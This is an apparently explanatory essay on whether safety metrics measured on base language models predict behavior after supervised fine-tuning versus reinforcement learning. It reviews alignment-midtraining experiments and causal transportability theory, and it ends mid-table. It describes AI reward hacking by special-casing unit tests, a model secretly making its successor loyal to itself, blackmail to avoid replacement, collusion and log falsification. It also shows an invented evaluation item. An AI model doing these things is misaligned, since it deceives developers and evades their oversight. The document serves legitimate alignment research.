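# Carrying base-model safety metrics from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning

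## What a base-model safety metric is and what post-training does to the model

A base-model safety metric is a number that developers measure on a language model before they train it to act as an assistant. They hope to use it to predict how safely the finished assistant will behave. The training in between, called post-training, varies widely between products. Some models mostly learn to imitate example answers, while others are then trained for weeks to increase an automatic score. Whether one metric can predict behavior after both kinds of training depends on how each kind changes the model's probabilities.

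### The base model and the measurement

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. It learns those probabilities in pretraining by predicting the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, papers and code. Midtraining continues this for a shorter time on selected data, and the resulting model is called a base model. The term "midtraining" has no agreed definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) applies it to any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically one with extra code, mathematics and instruction-formatted text, while *OctoThinker* (2025) defines it as a stage that uses less compute and data than pretraining but more than post-training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI trained a family of open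 base models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining, 100 billion in midtraining, and then another 50 or 100 billion of long documents.

A base model continues text. Given a request, it may answer, or it may write three more requests in the same style, as if the first had opened a list of exercises. So a measurement on a base model usually takes the form of a passage whose continuation is informative. An invented example:

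> An AI assistant is writing a function for a client. One unit test still fails, and the deadline is in ten minutes. What does the assistant do?
> (A) It tells the client that the test fails.
> (B) It adds a line that recognizes the test's input and returns the expected value.
> Answer:

Suppose the base model gives the token "A" a probability of 0.30 and "B" a probability of 0.10, with the remainder on tokens that aren't answers. Ignoring the remainder, B's share is 0.10/0.40, or 25 percent. The average of that share over many such questions is a base-model safety metric. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) built one from 4,174 two-option scenarios, each in eight formats because wording and the order of the options can sway the answer. They wanted to measure what they call an "alignment prior", the distribution over aligned and misaligned behaviors that a base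 model draws from when the prompt casts it as a particular persona. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) instead uses unfinished sentences, which base models and finished assistants can both complete without any change to the test.

The outcome in this example would be how often the finished assistant, working on a real program with a test that will not pass, writes the line that special-cases the test. It is measured from a long series of actions by an actual assistant, while the metric comes from one token about a hypothetical one. The metric can be useful even if the two numbers differ, as long as base models with higher metrics reliably become assistants with higher outcomes. For example, a metric of 25 percent could go with an outcome of 2 percent.

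Developers want such a number because they have to choose a base model long before they can see a finished one. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, some 47 of them for the base model, and Ettinger and colleagues estimate that it cost roughly $2.75 million. Even the much smaller models of Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 GPU-hours each. Post-training every candidate and picking the best would multiply the cost, since post-training itself takes many attempts. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, found that 91 to 93 percent of the compute for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning went into trial runs rather than the final ones. Developers also want the number because separate teams in industry often run the successive stages, as Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) describe in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, and tuning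 the whole chain end to end is too expensive.

Developers already routinely use proxy metrics to make early decisions that affect a model's capabilities. The Olmo 3 team compared mixtures of pretraining data by training one-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. Models that small score near chance on many benchmarks, so the team instead measured the probability each model assigned to known correct answers. A safety metric would similarly serve as an early proxy for behavior.

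### One prompt through post-training

Given the prompt "Write a Python function that returns the median of a list," with a file of unit tests attached, the base model might write the function, or it might continue with a second exercise about the mode.

The first stage of post-training is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of each token in a good response that has already been written for the prompt. Another model often writes these responses. Much of the example material for Olmo 3's reasoning version came from two existing reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. After training on about 2.25 million examples, each seen twice, the model answers requests in the manner of its examples. If none of them special-cases a test, SFT doesn't directly train the model to do so, although raising the probability of some responses always shifts the probabilities of others.

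Direct preference optimization (DPO), an optional second stage, trains the model on pairs of responses to the same prompt. For the median prompt, one response might handle an empty list while the other crashes on it. Training raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) does this with a simple cross-entropy loss, the same type of loss that SFT uses, and needs no separate model to score responses. For Olmo 3's reasoning version, the better responses came from a 32-billion-parameter model and the worse ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model in the same family. Other developers sample both responses from their own model after SFT. In both cases, the pairs are created before DPO begins.

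In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes several responses of its own, a scorer grades them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi et al., 2026) examines this loop step by step. Each sampled response is called a rollout. The score may come from a model trained to imitate human preferences or from a language model acting as judge. In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from an automatic check. Olmo 3's math check returns 1 if the answer matches a reference and 0 otherwise, and its code check runs the program against test cases.

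*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used way to turn scores into updates. For each prompt, the model samples a group of responses, 64 in that paper, and the scorer grades each one. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward to get its advantage. The update makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, with the size of the advantage setting the size of the change. The updated model then samples a new group.

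With eight attempts at the median function and three that pass, the average reward is 0.375, so each passing attempt has an advantage of +0.625 and each failing one −0.375. If one of the three passed by special-casing the tests, it gets the same +0.625 as the two honest solutions. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the model nothing, "however many of those rollouts were wrong," as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) puts it. (The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Olmo 3 leaves that step out.)

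*DeepSeekMath* puts all these methods into one formula, which makes the contrast between them exact. Write $q$ for the prompt, $o$ for the response, $o_t$ for its $t$-th token and $\pi_\theta$ for the model. Each method then changes the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{(q,o)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t} c(q,o,t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\right].$$

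The gradient term is the direction that makes a token more likely, and the coefficient $c$ scales it. In SFT, the responses come from a fixed dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and $c$ is always 1. In GRPO, the responses come from the current model, and $c$ depends on each response's score and can be negative. DPO makes some responses more likely and others less likely, as GRPO does, but its data is fixed in advance, as in SFT.

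### Distance from the starting model

Left to the reward alone, a model can drift toward anything that scores well, including broken prose if broken prose happens to pass the check. Many developers therefore charge the model for moving away from a frozen reference copy, usually the model as it stood after SFT. Up to a choice of scale, Clay and colleagues write the objective as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

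where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the charge. A larger $\beta$ holds the model closer. The distribution that strikes the best balance is an exponential tilt of the reference, which multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and renormalizes.

The distance $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, draw a response from the trained model, work out how many times more likely the trained model makes it than the reference did, take the logarithm, and average over many draws. Suppose the reference model special-cases the tests in 1 percent of its responses and the trained model does so in 10 percent. Counting only those two outcomes, special-casing or not, the divergence is

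$$0.10 \ln\frac{0.10}{0.01} + 0.90 \ln\frac{0.90}{0.99} \approx 0.230 - 0.086 = 0.144.$$

Any change in how the model writes the rest of its answers would add to this. A rise from 50 to 59 percent, also nine points, gives a divergence of only about 0.016, because divergence depends on ratios and going from 1 to 10 percent is a tenfold rise. Even so, the penalty can be small in practice. At β = 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the penalty for moving from 1 to 10 percent is about 0.006, while passing the tests gives a reward of 1.

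The KL penalty also penalizes distance from the checkpoint that entered RL, whereas the safety metric came from the base model, at least one stage earlier. *DeepSeekMath* describes an iterative variant that resets the reference to the current model at the start of each round, so the total distance can grow from round to round. Ettinger and colleagues removed the KL term from Olmo 3's RL to allow less restricted updates, and they report no instability or over-optimization as a result.

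Choices like these make up a recipe, which is everything that defines a post-training run: the methods and their data, the reward, the order of the prompts, the KL penalty, the learning rate, the number of rollouts and the length of training. The same base model can be post-trained with many different recipes.

### Light and heavy post-training

Post-training is light when it uses relatively few update steps and few or no rollouts and ends close to the starting model, and heavy when it uses many of both and ends far away. The two 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 show the range. According to Morrison and colleagues, the stages they share, from pretraining through a first round of SFT, took 1.12 million GPU-hours. The remaining stages took 7,128 GPU-hours for the version that answers directly and 96,561 for the version that reasons at length first. In the RL stage alone, the direct version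 trained on about 564 million tokens and the reasoning version on 18.7 billion. The reasoning version was first released after 750 RL steps, and the team later extended the same run to 2,300.

Compute is only a rough guide to how far post-training moves a model from its starting point. Long rollouts use a lot of compute even when they change the model little, and a high learning rate can change it a lot in a few steps. KL divergence from the starting model measures this change more directly, and developers can estimate it even when training does not penalize it.

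Light and heavy recipes can also differ in kind, and counting steps or GPU-hours doesn't measure that difference. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 went through heavy SFT on millions of examples, but that was still imitation, whereas even the light RL used for the direct-answer version reinforced responses the model generated itself. A developer can read every response that an SFT run will reinforce before it starts. In RL, those responses don't exist beforehand, and each update changes what the model produces next, so a trick that scores well in one batch can turn up more often in the following one.

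Suppose a developer has two candidate base models. The metric favors the first, and after a modest round of SFT on both, the first special-cases fewer tests, as predicted. But the product will go through thousands of steps of RLVR in which passing the tests is the reward. What can the developer infer from the metric and the post-SFT check about how the two models will behave after RLVR?

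## The same alignment documents under two post-training recipes

The closest thing to a test of that developer's problem is a comparison of two experiments. Tice and colleagues added text about well-behaved or badly behaved AI to the training of several base models, then gave every model the same SFT and DPO. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (OpenAI, March 2026) trained a much stronger model on some of the same text and followed it with RLVR. Large differences between the base models remained after SFT and DPO. After RLVR, the differences were small on questions close to the added text and mostly absent elsewhere. A lot else changed between the two experiments, so RL may not be why the differences were smaller in the second.

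### Different pretraining data, the same light recipe

People write a great deal about AIs that deceive their makers or seize power. Tice and colleagues suspected that models get their alignment prior partly from this text, learning from it what to expect of an AI and then behaving that way. To find out, they pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, midtrained them on another 50 billion, and varied only the material about AI:

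- *Unfiltered*: the ordinary mix.
- *Filtered*: the same mix after a keyword blocklist had removed most discussion of AI, about 9 percent of the pretraining data.
- *Misalignment-upsampled*: the ordinary mix plus synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the tokens, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and takes the misaligned option.
- *Alignment-upsampled*: the same, except that the AI takes the aligned option.

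The base-model safety metric is the share of misaligned answers on the team's two-option questions. In one question, a model designing its own successor can make it follow the developers' specification, or make it loyal to the model's own values while only appearing to comply. Of the questions, 2,671 draw on blog posts, essays and podcasts (the "article questions"), and for each one the team generated about 2,800 documents of each kind describing similar scenarios. The other 1,503 draw on a textbook. The team generated no documents for these, so it can use them to check whether an effect reaches beyond the scenarios in the added text.

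On the article questions, the unfiltered base model chose the misaligned option 45 percent of the time, the filtered one 31 percent, the misalignment-upsampled one 51 percent and the alignment-upsampled one 9 percent. On the textbook questions, the rates were 40, 22, 40 and 6 percent, in the same order. So the aligned documents had a large effect that carried over to new scenarios, while the misaligned ones had a small effect, and only on the article questions.

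All the models then went through the same post-training, which consisted of two passies over 2.15 million conversations, then DPO on 270,000 pairs of responses. About 150,000 of the conversations and 26,000 of the pairs concerned safety. The table gives the rates before and after post-training, in percent. For the "after" columns, the models were given a system prompt, an instruction placed ahead of the conversation, that describes the model as helpful, honest and harmless (HHH). The table also includes models that received the synthetic documents late, either only during midtraining or in an extra billion tokens of training after it.

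| Added documents | Base, article | Base, textbook | After SFT and DPO, article | After SFT and DPO, textbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unfiltered) | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
| None (filtered) | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 | 23.1 |
| Misaligned, throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 |
| Misaligned, in midtraining | 67.2 | 59.8 | 42.3 | 38.0 |
| Misaligned, after midtraining | 73.5 | 67.9 | 42.6 | 38.1 |
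| Aligned, throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| Aligned, in midtraining | 6.0 | 4.3 | 13.8 | 13.3 |
| Aligned, after midtraining | 0.9 | 0.6 | 9.4 | 8.7 |

The main result is that, after identical post-training, the rate on article questions is 9 percent for the alignment-upsampled model and 34 percent for the unfiltered one. The base metric still ranks these models fairly well. Across the eight rows, the rank correlation between base and final rates on article questions is 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical order.

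Most of that correlation comes from wide gaps between groups of models, and the metric is a much worse predictor within each group. The unfiltered model and the one with misaligned documents throughout both had a base rate of 40 percent on textbook questions, but after post-training their rates were 31 and 15 percent, respectively. Conversely, adding the aligned documents at the very end gave a base rate on article questions a tenth as high as adding them throughout, but the two models had about the same rate after post-training.

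The misalignment-upsampled model had the worst rate on article questions of the original four base models, yet after post-training its rate was well below the unfiltered model's. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make the behavior easier for post-training to target. That may be right, but adding the same kind of documents late left models worse than the unfiltered one, so the timing would have to matter a good deal. They trained only one model per data mix, and their error bars cover only the wording and order of the questions, so a second training run might not repeat the reversal.

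This experiment is an easy test for the metric because the recipe included no RL and the outcome is nearly the same measurement as the metric, with the finished models answering the same two-option questions. Even so, the gap between the best and worst models on article questions shrank from 73 points to 33, so a good part of the narrowing that people might attribute to RL can happen without it.

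### The same documents before a reasoning run

OpenAI started from a model the size of o4-mini, one of its 2025 reasoning models, just after ordinary pretraining. The team trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of the aligned documents and another on the same amount of the misaligned documents, and a third copy skipped this step. All three then went through SFT and RLVR on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. The team left out safety training because it could have amplified or masked the effect of the documents. The finished models did about equally well on tests of science knowledge and competitive programming, so a difference in general ability is unlikely to explain any difference in behavior.

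On the two-option questions, the three versions ranked as expected, with the one trained on aligned documents best and the one trained on misaligned documents worst. The gaps were smaller than in the earlier experiment, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three versions gave aligned answers far more often than in the earlier experiment, which left less room for a gap. Three models can be ranked in only six ways, so chance alone would produce the expected order one time in six. The agreement between the article and textbook questions adds little evidence, because the same three models answered both.

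The chat tests covered a wider range of behavior, including compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models, deception in conversations drawn from real ChatGPT use, and a scenario in which the model can blackmail someone to avoid replacement. The model trained on aligned documents and the one trained on misaligned documents scored similarly on five of the seven tests. The aligned-document model did better on the blackmail test, and the misaligned-document model did better on a set of dilemmas about long-term human well-being. Both did at least as well on every test as the model trained on neither kind of document.

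That last result is a problem for the documents and also for a metric that ranks base models by how often they pick the misaligned option. Such a metric would presumably put the version with misaligned documents last, but on these tests the version with no documents came last or tied for last. OpenAI suggests that the documents made alignment a more prominent idea for the model, regardless of what the AI in the story chose.

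The agentic tests, in which the model acts over several steps, are the most relevant to the developer in the earlier example. Some check for covert rule-breaking, and others set coding problems that a model can pass only by cheating the unit tests. The three versions' average scores across these tests didn't differ significantly. On individual tests, the version trained on the aligned documents scored best on two (collusion between agents and falsifying logs) and worst on another (checking a long document).

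### Whether RL closed the gaps

OpenAI reports that the effects "tend to disappear once the model undergoes reasoning post training," and later papers cite the experiment for roughly that claim. But the two experiments differ in more than RL. A selection diagram, a causal graph that marks the mechanisms that differ between two settings, would need a mark for nearly every row of the table below.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
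|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch | The size of o4-mini, with standard pretraining |
| Synthetic documents | 0.5 billion tokens if added late, 5.5 billion if added throughout | 0.34 billion tokens |
| Stage | Throughout, in midtraining, or just after it, always mixed with other text | Just after pretraining, with no other text mixed in |
| Post-training | SFT and DPO | SFT and RLVR |
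| Safety data in post-training | About 176,000 examples and pairs | None |
| Reasoning before answering | No | Yes |
| Outcomes | Two-option questions | Two-option questions, chat tests, agentic tests |

The difference in what was measured may matter most. Tice and colleagues didn't test whether the documents affected agentic behavior, because their models were too weak for such tests, so there may have been no effect to lose. Perhaps stories about AIs making good choices would not have changed how a model handles an impossible coding task after any recipe, including SFT. Reasoning is another possible explanation. A model that reasons before answering a two-option question may work out which answer its developers would approve of, and three models that do this will score alike whatever documents they were trained on earlier.

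OpenAI tracked the scores during RL, and the beginning of each curve is close to what a developer would see after SFT alone. On the two-option questions, the scores of the version with aligned documents and the version without documents both stayed level or fell slightly over the run. The gap between them can't have changed much, so it was probably already small at the first RL step, and whatever made it smaller than in the first experiment had mostly acted by then. The score of the version with misaligned documents rose and later fell, so its distance from the others depends on when the run stops.

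RL had a larger effect on the chat results. Scores on every chat test except blackmail improved over the run, although the reward covered only mathematics, coding and reasoning. The two versions trained on documents about alignment had the clearest lead over the version trained without them in the early steps. RL therefore probably closed part of the gap between them, but the metric measures a different gap.

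Neither group ran the crossed experiment that would settle the question. Researchers would measure the metric on each model in one set of base models, then score the same outcomes once after SFT alone and again after RL, with several training runs of each kind. Tice and colleagues have released their models, so running this experiment on their documents would need no new pretraining.

### Experiments that change only the post-training method

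Later in 2026, two groups ran SFT and RL side by side on midtrained models, though on artificial tasks. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, came closest to the missing comparison. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading runs. The clerk can follow a charter, a list of rules about which crews qualify and whose turn it is, or pick the cheapest crew. The team midtrained a model on documents about clerks who follow the charter. They then trained it on assignments where the crew required by the charter was also the cheapest, so that this training didn't favor either motive. They tested it on assignments where the charter required a more expensive crew.

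When the second stage was SFT, the charter documents raised the rate of charter-following choices by 34 percent over a control model. With GRPO instead, and no reasoning before the answer, the difference was 8 percent, and both models learned to prefer the cheapest crew. A version that reasoned first moderately favored the charter before any RL, and 256 steps of RL reduced that preference only slightly. In its reasoning, it often cited the charter, sometimes word for word, but still chose the cheapest crew.

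Both rules earn the same reward, but RL may favor price because finding the lowest price is easier than applying several tie-breaking rules in order. Early in RL, attempts that go by price would then be correct more often, and training would reinforce them. SFT supplies the correct answer, so this advantage doesn't arise. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

This is a toy task, with one training run for most conditions. Also, to get a model that could reason, Baines and colleagues midtrained a base model and added the resulting weight changes to an existing finished assistant, so the models compared here didn't come straight from a base model. Still, the comparison is direct evidence that the same midtraining can look effective under SFT and nearly useless under RL on the same task.

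SFT doesn't reliably preserve the effect either. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of a larger model's 8,192 SFT examples with ones where the clerk picks the cheaper crew over the one the charter requires. The rate of charter-following choices fell from 90 percent to 13 percent, but in ordinary conversation the model's responses still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as much as before. A metric based on a model's stated values would have missed the change.

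The second side-by-side test concerns harmful advice. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) midtrained a 120-billion-parameter base model on documents that describe a "quarantine" mode, marked by a newly invented token. AIs may misbehave in this mode but behave well outside it. Hoping the bad behavior would stay inside the mode, the team then trained the model to give dangerous advice with the token present and tested it with the token absent.

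Under SFT, every set of unsafe-behavior documents worked partially. On new questions like those in training, the most varied set cut the rate of misaligned answers from 49 percent to 21 percent. Documents unrelated to safety, such as ones about an AI that relates every query to baking while in the special mode, also lowered the rate, by an average of 9 points on these questions and 13 on broader tests. Under RL, where a judge model rewarded dangerous advice, the unrelated documents failed, and the narrower safety documents only slowed the spread of bad behavior. The most varied set kept misalignment near zero in every run of the main RL experiment. A developer who compared the document sets only after SFT would therefore have approved some that don't prevent misalignment under RL.

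O'Brien and colleagues also found that repeated RL runs of the same setup varied widely in the step at which misbehavior began to rise sharply, and that some setups limited the misbehavior in one run but not in another. The method also worked inconsistently in a smaller model of the same family and had mixed results in a larger one. The variation between runs is a reason to be careful with OpenAI's results too, since they rest on one run for each version.

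Whether the effects of midtraining last seems to depend on what later training rewards. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a small Claude model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants it to follow, then ran RL in environments that reward harmless behavior. The improvement lasted through RL and added to what RL achieved. But the RL rewarded behavior that the documents also encouraged, and the team doesn't claim that its methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, by contrast, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) rewarded models for breaking the rules they had learned. The models still learned to break them, though a little more slowly in one setting.

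The effect of alignment documents can also fade without any reward. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 documents that link AI assistants with compassion for animals. It scored 77 percent on their test of compassionate reasoning, against 40 percent for a model trained on question-and-answer pairs. This advantage disappeared after instruction tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples. Their document set was tiny compared with the billions of tokens in the first experiment, which may explain why the results differ.

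### How much pretraining matters for the finished model

These experiments bear on a broader dispute about whether base-model tendencies matter much in the end. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that pretraining is "a minority influence" on a model's final alignment. The group wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and critics had worried that stories like it might teach AIs to misbehave. The group replies that assistants such as Claude mostly behave as their developers trained them to, and very little like the robots of science fiction. It adds that even unintended traits such as flattery seem to come more from what post-training rewarded than from web text.

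AI Futures Project expects RL to widen this imbalance. Training on hard problems teaches a model to pursue success, and the group predicted in a reply to a reader that the agency learned this way will "mostly supersede" goals from pretraining. It also expects RL's share of training compute to grow, perhaps to half, and suspects, based only on intuition, that influence over values roughly follows compute.

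As evidence, AI Futures Project cites a 2025 Anthropic experiment. Researchers trained Claude on invented documents saying that Claude often reward hacks, and Claude then reward hacked more often. Most kinds of post-training removed this tendency almost entirely, but RL that rewarded only the format of answers left some of it.

The results of Tice and colleagues offer a reply, at least for SFT and DPO. Half a billion tokens of synthetic documents at the end of base-model training, about 0.1 percent of the total, moved the base model's rate on article questions from 45 percent to 1 or 74 percent, depending on the kind of document. SFT then used about eight times as many tokens, yet after SFT and DPO the two models were still at 9 and 43 percent, respectively. Influence therefore doesn't follow compute in any simple way. But the documents that moved the base models most came last, and RL comes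 later still, which weakens this reply.

The two sides may disagree less than it seems, because post-training may change behavior only in the situations it covers. The safety data in the first experiment mostly concerned misuse and toxic content, while the questions were about deception and power-seeking. Kutasov and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why an older Claude model would blackmail people in test scenarios. Its safety training consisted almost entirely of chat, and they think it fell back on expectations from pretraining in unfamiliar agentic situations. The Anthropic experiment fits too, since format-only RL didn't address the behavior in question. If so, a base-model metric should predict behavior best in situations that post-training doesn't cover. OpenAI's agentic results are the hardest to explain this way, because that recipe contained no safety training and the differences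 were still missing.

Someone choosing between base models that will all receive the same post-training needs to know how much the finished models will differ, which is not quite the same as how important pretraining is overall. Even if post-training accounts for nearly all of an assistant's good behavior, any difference between the finished models comes from the base models, apart from chance variation between runs, so a metric that predicts that difference is worth having. In the first experiment, the unfiltered and alignment-upsampled models still differed by 25 points after post-training. On the agentic tests in the second experiment, there was no clear difference to predict.

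## State the claim and mark what differs between the recipes

The developer with two candidate base models knows that the first has the better metric and special-cases fewer tests after SFT. To conclude anything about RLVR from that, the developer needs a reason to think the relation between metric and outcome stays the same, or changes in a known way, when the recipe changes. Epidemiologists and social scientists face the same problem when they want to apply the result of a trial in one place to another. They call it external validity and have worked out formal conditions under which a result carries over. Anyone who relies on the metric can use those conditions to identify their assumptions, although the conditions contain no facts about neural networks.

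### From Los Angeles to New York

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, start from a randomized trial in Los Angeles that estimates the effect of a treatment separately for each age group. Researchers want to know the effect in New York, where they have run no trial and where people are older on average. If the treatment works equally well in both cities on people of the same age, the researchers can take the effect for each age group from Los Angeles and weight it by the share of New Yorkers in that group:

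$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z).$$

Here $x$ is the treatment, $y$ the outcome and $z$ the age group. The asterisk marks New York, and $do(x)$ means that experimenters assign the treatment instead of observing who chooses to take it. This transport formula holds only under an independence condition: among people of the same age who received the same treatment, knowing which city someone lives in doesn't help predict the outcome.

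Some variables that differ between the cities can't be used in place of age. Suppose the researchers recorded language proficiency instead, which tends to go with age but has no effect on the outcome, and found that it differs between the two cities. The Los Angeles result applies in New York without adjustment if the age distributions are the same and New Yorkers just acquire the skill younger, but it needs adjusting if New Yorkers are older. The recorded data can look identical in both cases, so the researchers have to know why the cities differ, and not just compare their statistics, to decide how to carry the result over.

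A selection diagram is a way to write that knowledge down. It starts with a causal graph that holds in both settings, with an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly affects. The analyst then adds a square node pointing at every variable whose mechanism might differ between the settings. In the age example, a square points at age and none points at the outcome. Pearl and Bareinboim call a causal relation transportable if its value in the new setting follows uniquely, in every model that fits the diagram, from the experiments and observations in the old setting and the observations in the new one. (Epidemiologists also use the word in other ways, and *Transporting* describes the definitions as still shifting.)

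Leaving out a square requires a stronger assumption than including one. As Bareinboim and Pearl (2013) note in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, a variable without a square is assumed to have its value set by the same mechanism in both settings. Someone unwilling to assume that about any variable must put a square on all of them and estimate the effect from scratch in the new setting.

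### A change that reweighting can handle and one that it can't

Suppose a finished model misbehaves on 2 percent of coding prompts and 10 percent of chat prompts. On an even mix, it misbehaves 6 percent of the time. If a customer will send 80 percent coding prompts and 20 percent chat prompts, the expected rate is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 percent. This is the transport formula with the kind of prompt in place of age, and it lets the developer estimate the rate without testing on the customer's own prompts. It assumes that the customer's coding prompts are like the ones in the test. If the customer sends long agentic tasks and the test used short exercises, "coding" is too coarse a category and the developer has to split it.

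Suppose the mix stays even but the reward changes, so that the model earns points for passing unit tests. The rates of 2 and 10 percent came from a model trained with the old reward. Under the new reward they might be 15 and 8 percent, which would make the overall rate 11.5 percent, or they might both fall. The formula has no term for the reward, so it gives 6 percent whatever the new reward is, even if it directly rewards misbehavior. Changing the weights couldn't produce 11.5 percent either, because every weighted average of 2 and 10 lies between 2 and 10.

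The trading-clerk experiment by Baines and colleagues is a small, real example of this. They could not have used any reweighting of the assignments in the SFT arm to predict how much weaker the effect of their charter documents would be under GRPO.

### The diagram for post-training

The graph for the developer's problem has five variables: the pretraining data, the base model, the metric, the recipe and the outcome. The pretraining data affects the base model, which affects both the metric and the outcome. The recipe also affects the outcome. No arrow runs from the metric to the outcome, because measuring a model doesn't change it.

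The metric corresponds to language proficiency in the earlier example, and what the base model has actually learned corresponds to age. The metric is informative only if its relationship to those underlying traits is the same in every base model the developer considers. This condition can fail even when the recipe stays the same, as it did for the two base models of Tice and colleagues that tied on the textbook questions but finished far apart.

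Changing the mix of user prompts puts a square on the prompts. Given the kind of prompt the model received, that square is independent of the outcome, so reweighting works. Changing the reward alters how training turns a base model into a finished one, so the square points directly at the outcome. No measured variable can come between them, so the independence condition fails however much the developer records about the base model.

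Pointing the square at the recipe, as a variable that takes a different value in the new setting, doesn't avoid this problem if the original study covered only SFT. The condition holds formally, since the setting adds no information once the recipe is known. But the formula then requires the outcome rate among models in the original study that went through the new recipe, and there are no such models.

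That leaves two ways to get an answer. The first is for the developer to collect outcomes under the target recipe itself. Pearl and Bareinboim call the corresponding case "trivially transportable", because the answer comes entirely from the new setting. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* likewise recommends that a validation study for a medical risk score represent the population and setting where the score will be used. This is sound advice, but following it for every candidate would require the full post-training runs that the metric was supposed to avoid.

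The cheaper route uses a measured intermediate variable. Pearl and Bareinboim's example is a marker such as cholesterol, which lies on the path between a drug and heart disease. If the two settings differ only in how the marker responds to the drug, and nothing else affects both the drug's use and the marker, researchers can keep the effects they estimated for each marker level and reweight them by how often each level occurs after treatment in the new setting:

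$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z \mid x).$$

In post-training, the marker could be whether a model develops a habit of special-casing tests in its own RL rollouts. Suppose that in earlier runs, models with the habit later special-cased 20 percent of clients' tests and models without it special-cased 1 percent, regardless of base model. The developer runs ten pilots of the new recipe from each of two candidate base models. Three pilots from the first base model develop the habit, and six from the second do. The predicted rates of special-casing clients' tests are 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 1 = 6.7 percent for the first base model and 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 1 = 12.4 percent for the second.

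This works only if the new reward affects the outcome entirely through whether the habit forms. A reward that also penalized visible cheating might produce models that special-case tests only where no reviewer will look. The relationship between the habit and the outcome would then change, and the square would be back on the outcome. The pilots also have to run long enough for the habit to appear. A marker measured near the end of training is more likely to capture the reward's full effect than one measured early, but it saves less compute.

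### Carrying a prediction and carrying a causal effect

The claim can be predictive or causal, and the two are easy to confuse. A developer choosing between existing base models needs the predictive claim, that the model with the lower metric will misbehave less after RLVR. A pretraining team deciding what to train on needs the causal claim, that filtering the pretraining data or adding documents to it will reduce the finished model's misbehavior after RLVR.

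A metric can support the prediction but be useless for the causal claim. If a team trained its base model on the correct answers to thousands of two-option safety questions, the metric would improve sharply, but the finished model might behave exactly as before. The causal claim can also hold where the prediction fails, since a change to the pretraining data might improve the finished model through traits the metric doesn't measure. Experiments by Tice and colleagues and by OpenAI mainly estimate the causal effects of added documents. They test the metric only indirectly, by providing a few base models that score differently on it.

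Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, set out the conditions for the predictive claim. They consider researchers who have predictors and outcomes for one population, but only predictors for the population they care about. The developer is in the same position, with metrics for every candidate but no outcomes under the new recipe. Their main condition is that, among cases with the same predictors, the outcome has the same distribution in both populations. The predictors need not cause the outcome. If the condition holds, researchers can estimate how well a prediction model will do in the new population by giving more weight to the old cases that resemble the new ones. This is valid even if the model describes the true relation poorly.

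They also introduce the term "prediction error modifier" for a variable associated with the size of the prediction error. Suppose a metric's predictions are off by 1 point on average for small base models and by 6 points for large ones. In a validation set with nine small models for every large one, the average error is 1.5 points. A developer whose candidates are all large should expect an average error of 6 points, even though the relation between metric and outcome hasn't changed. Weighting the validation models to match the candidates fixes this problem, but it doesn't fix a changed reward, which breaks the main condition.

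### Ranking, slope and level

Even a predictive claim can carry over in part. For example, three base models might have metrics of 10, 20 and 30 percent, and outcomes after SFT of 2, 4 and 6 percent. Each extra 10 points on the metric then goes with 2 more points on the outcome. The table uses invented numbers to show what might happen under three other recipes.

| | First model | Second model | Third model | What carried over from SFT |
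|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | 10 | 20 | 30 | |
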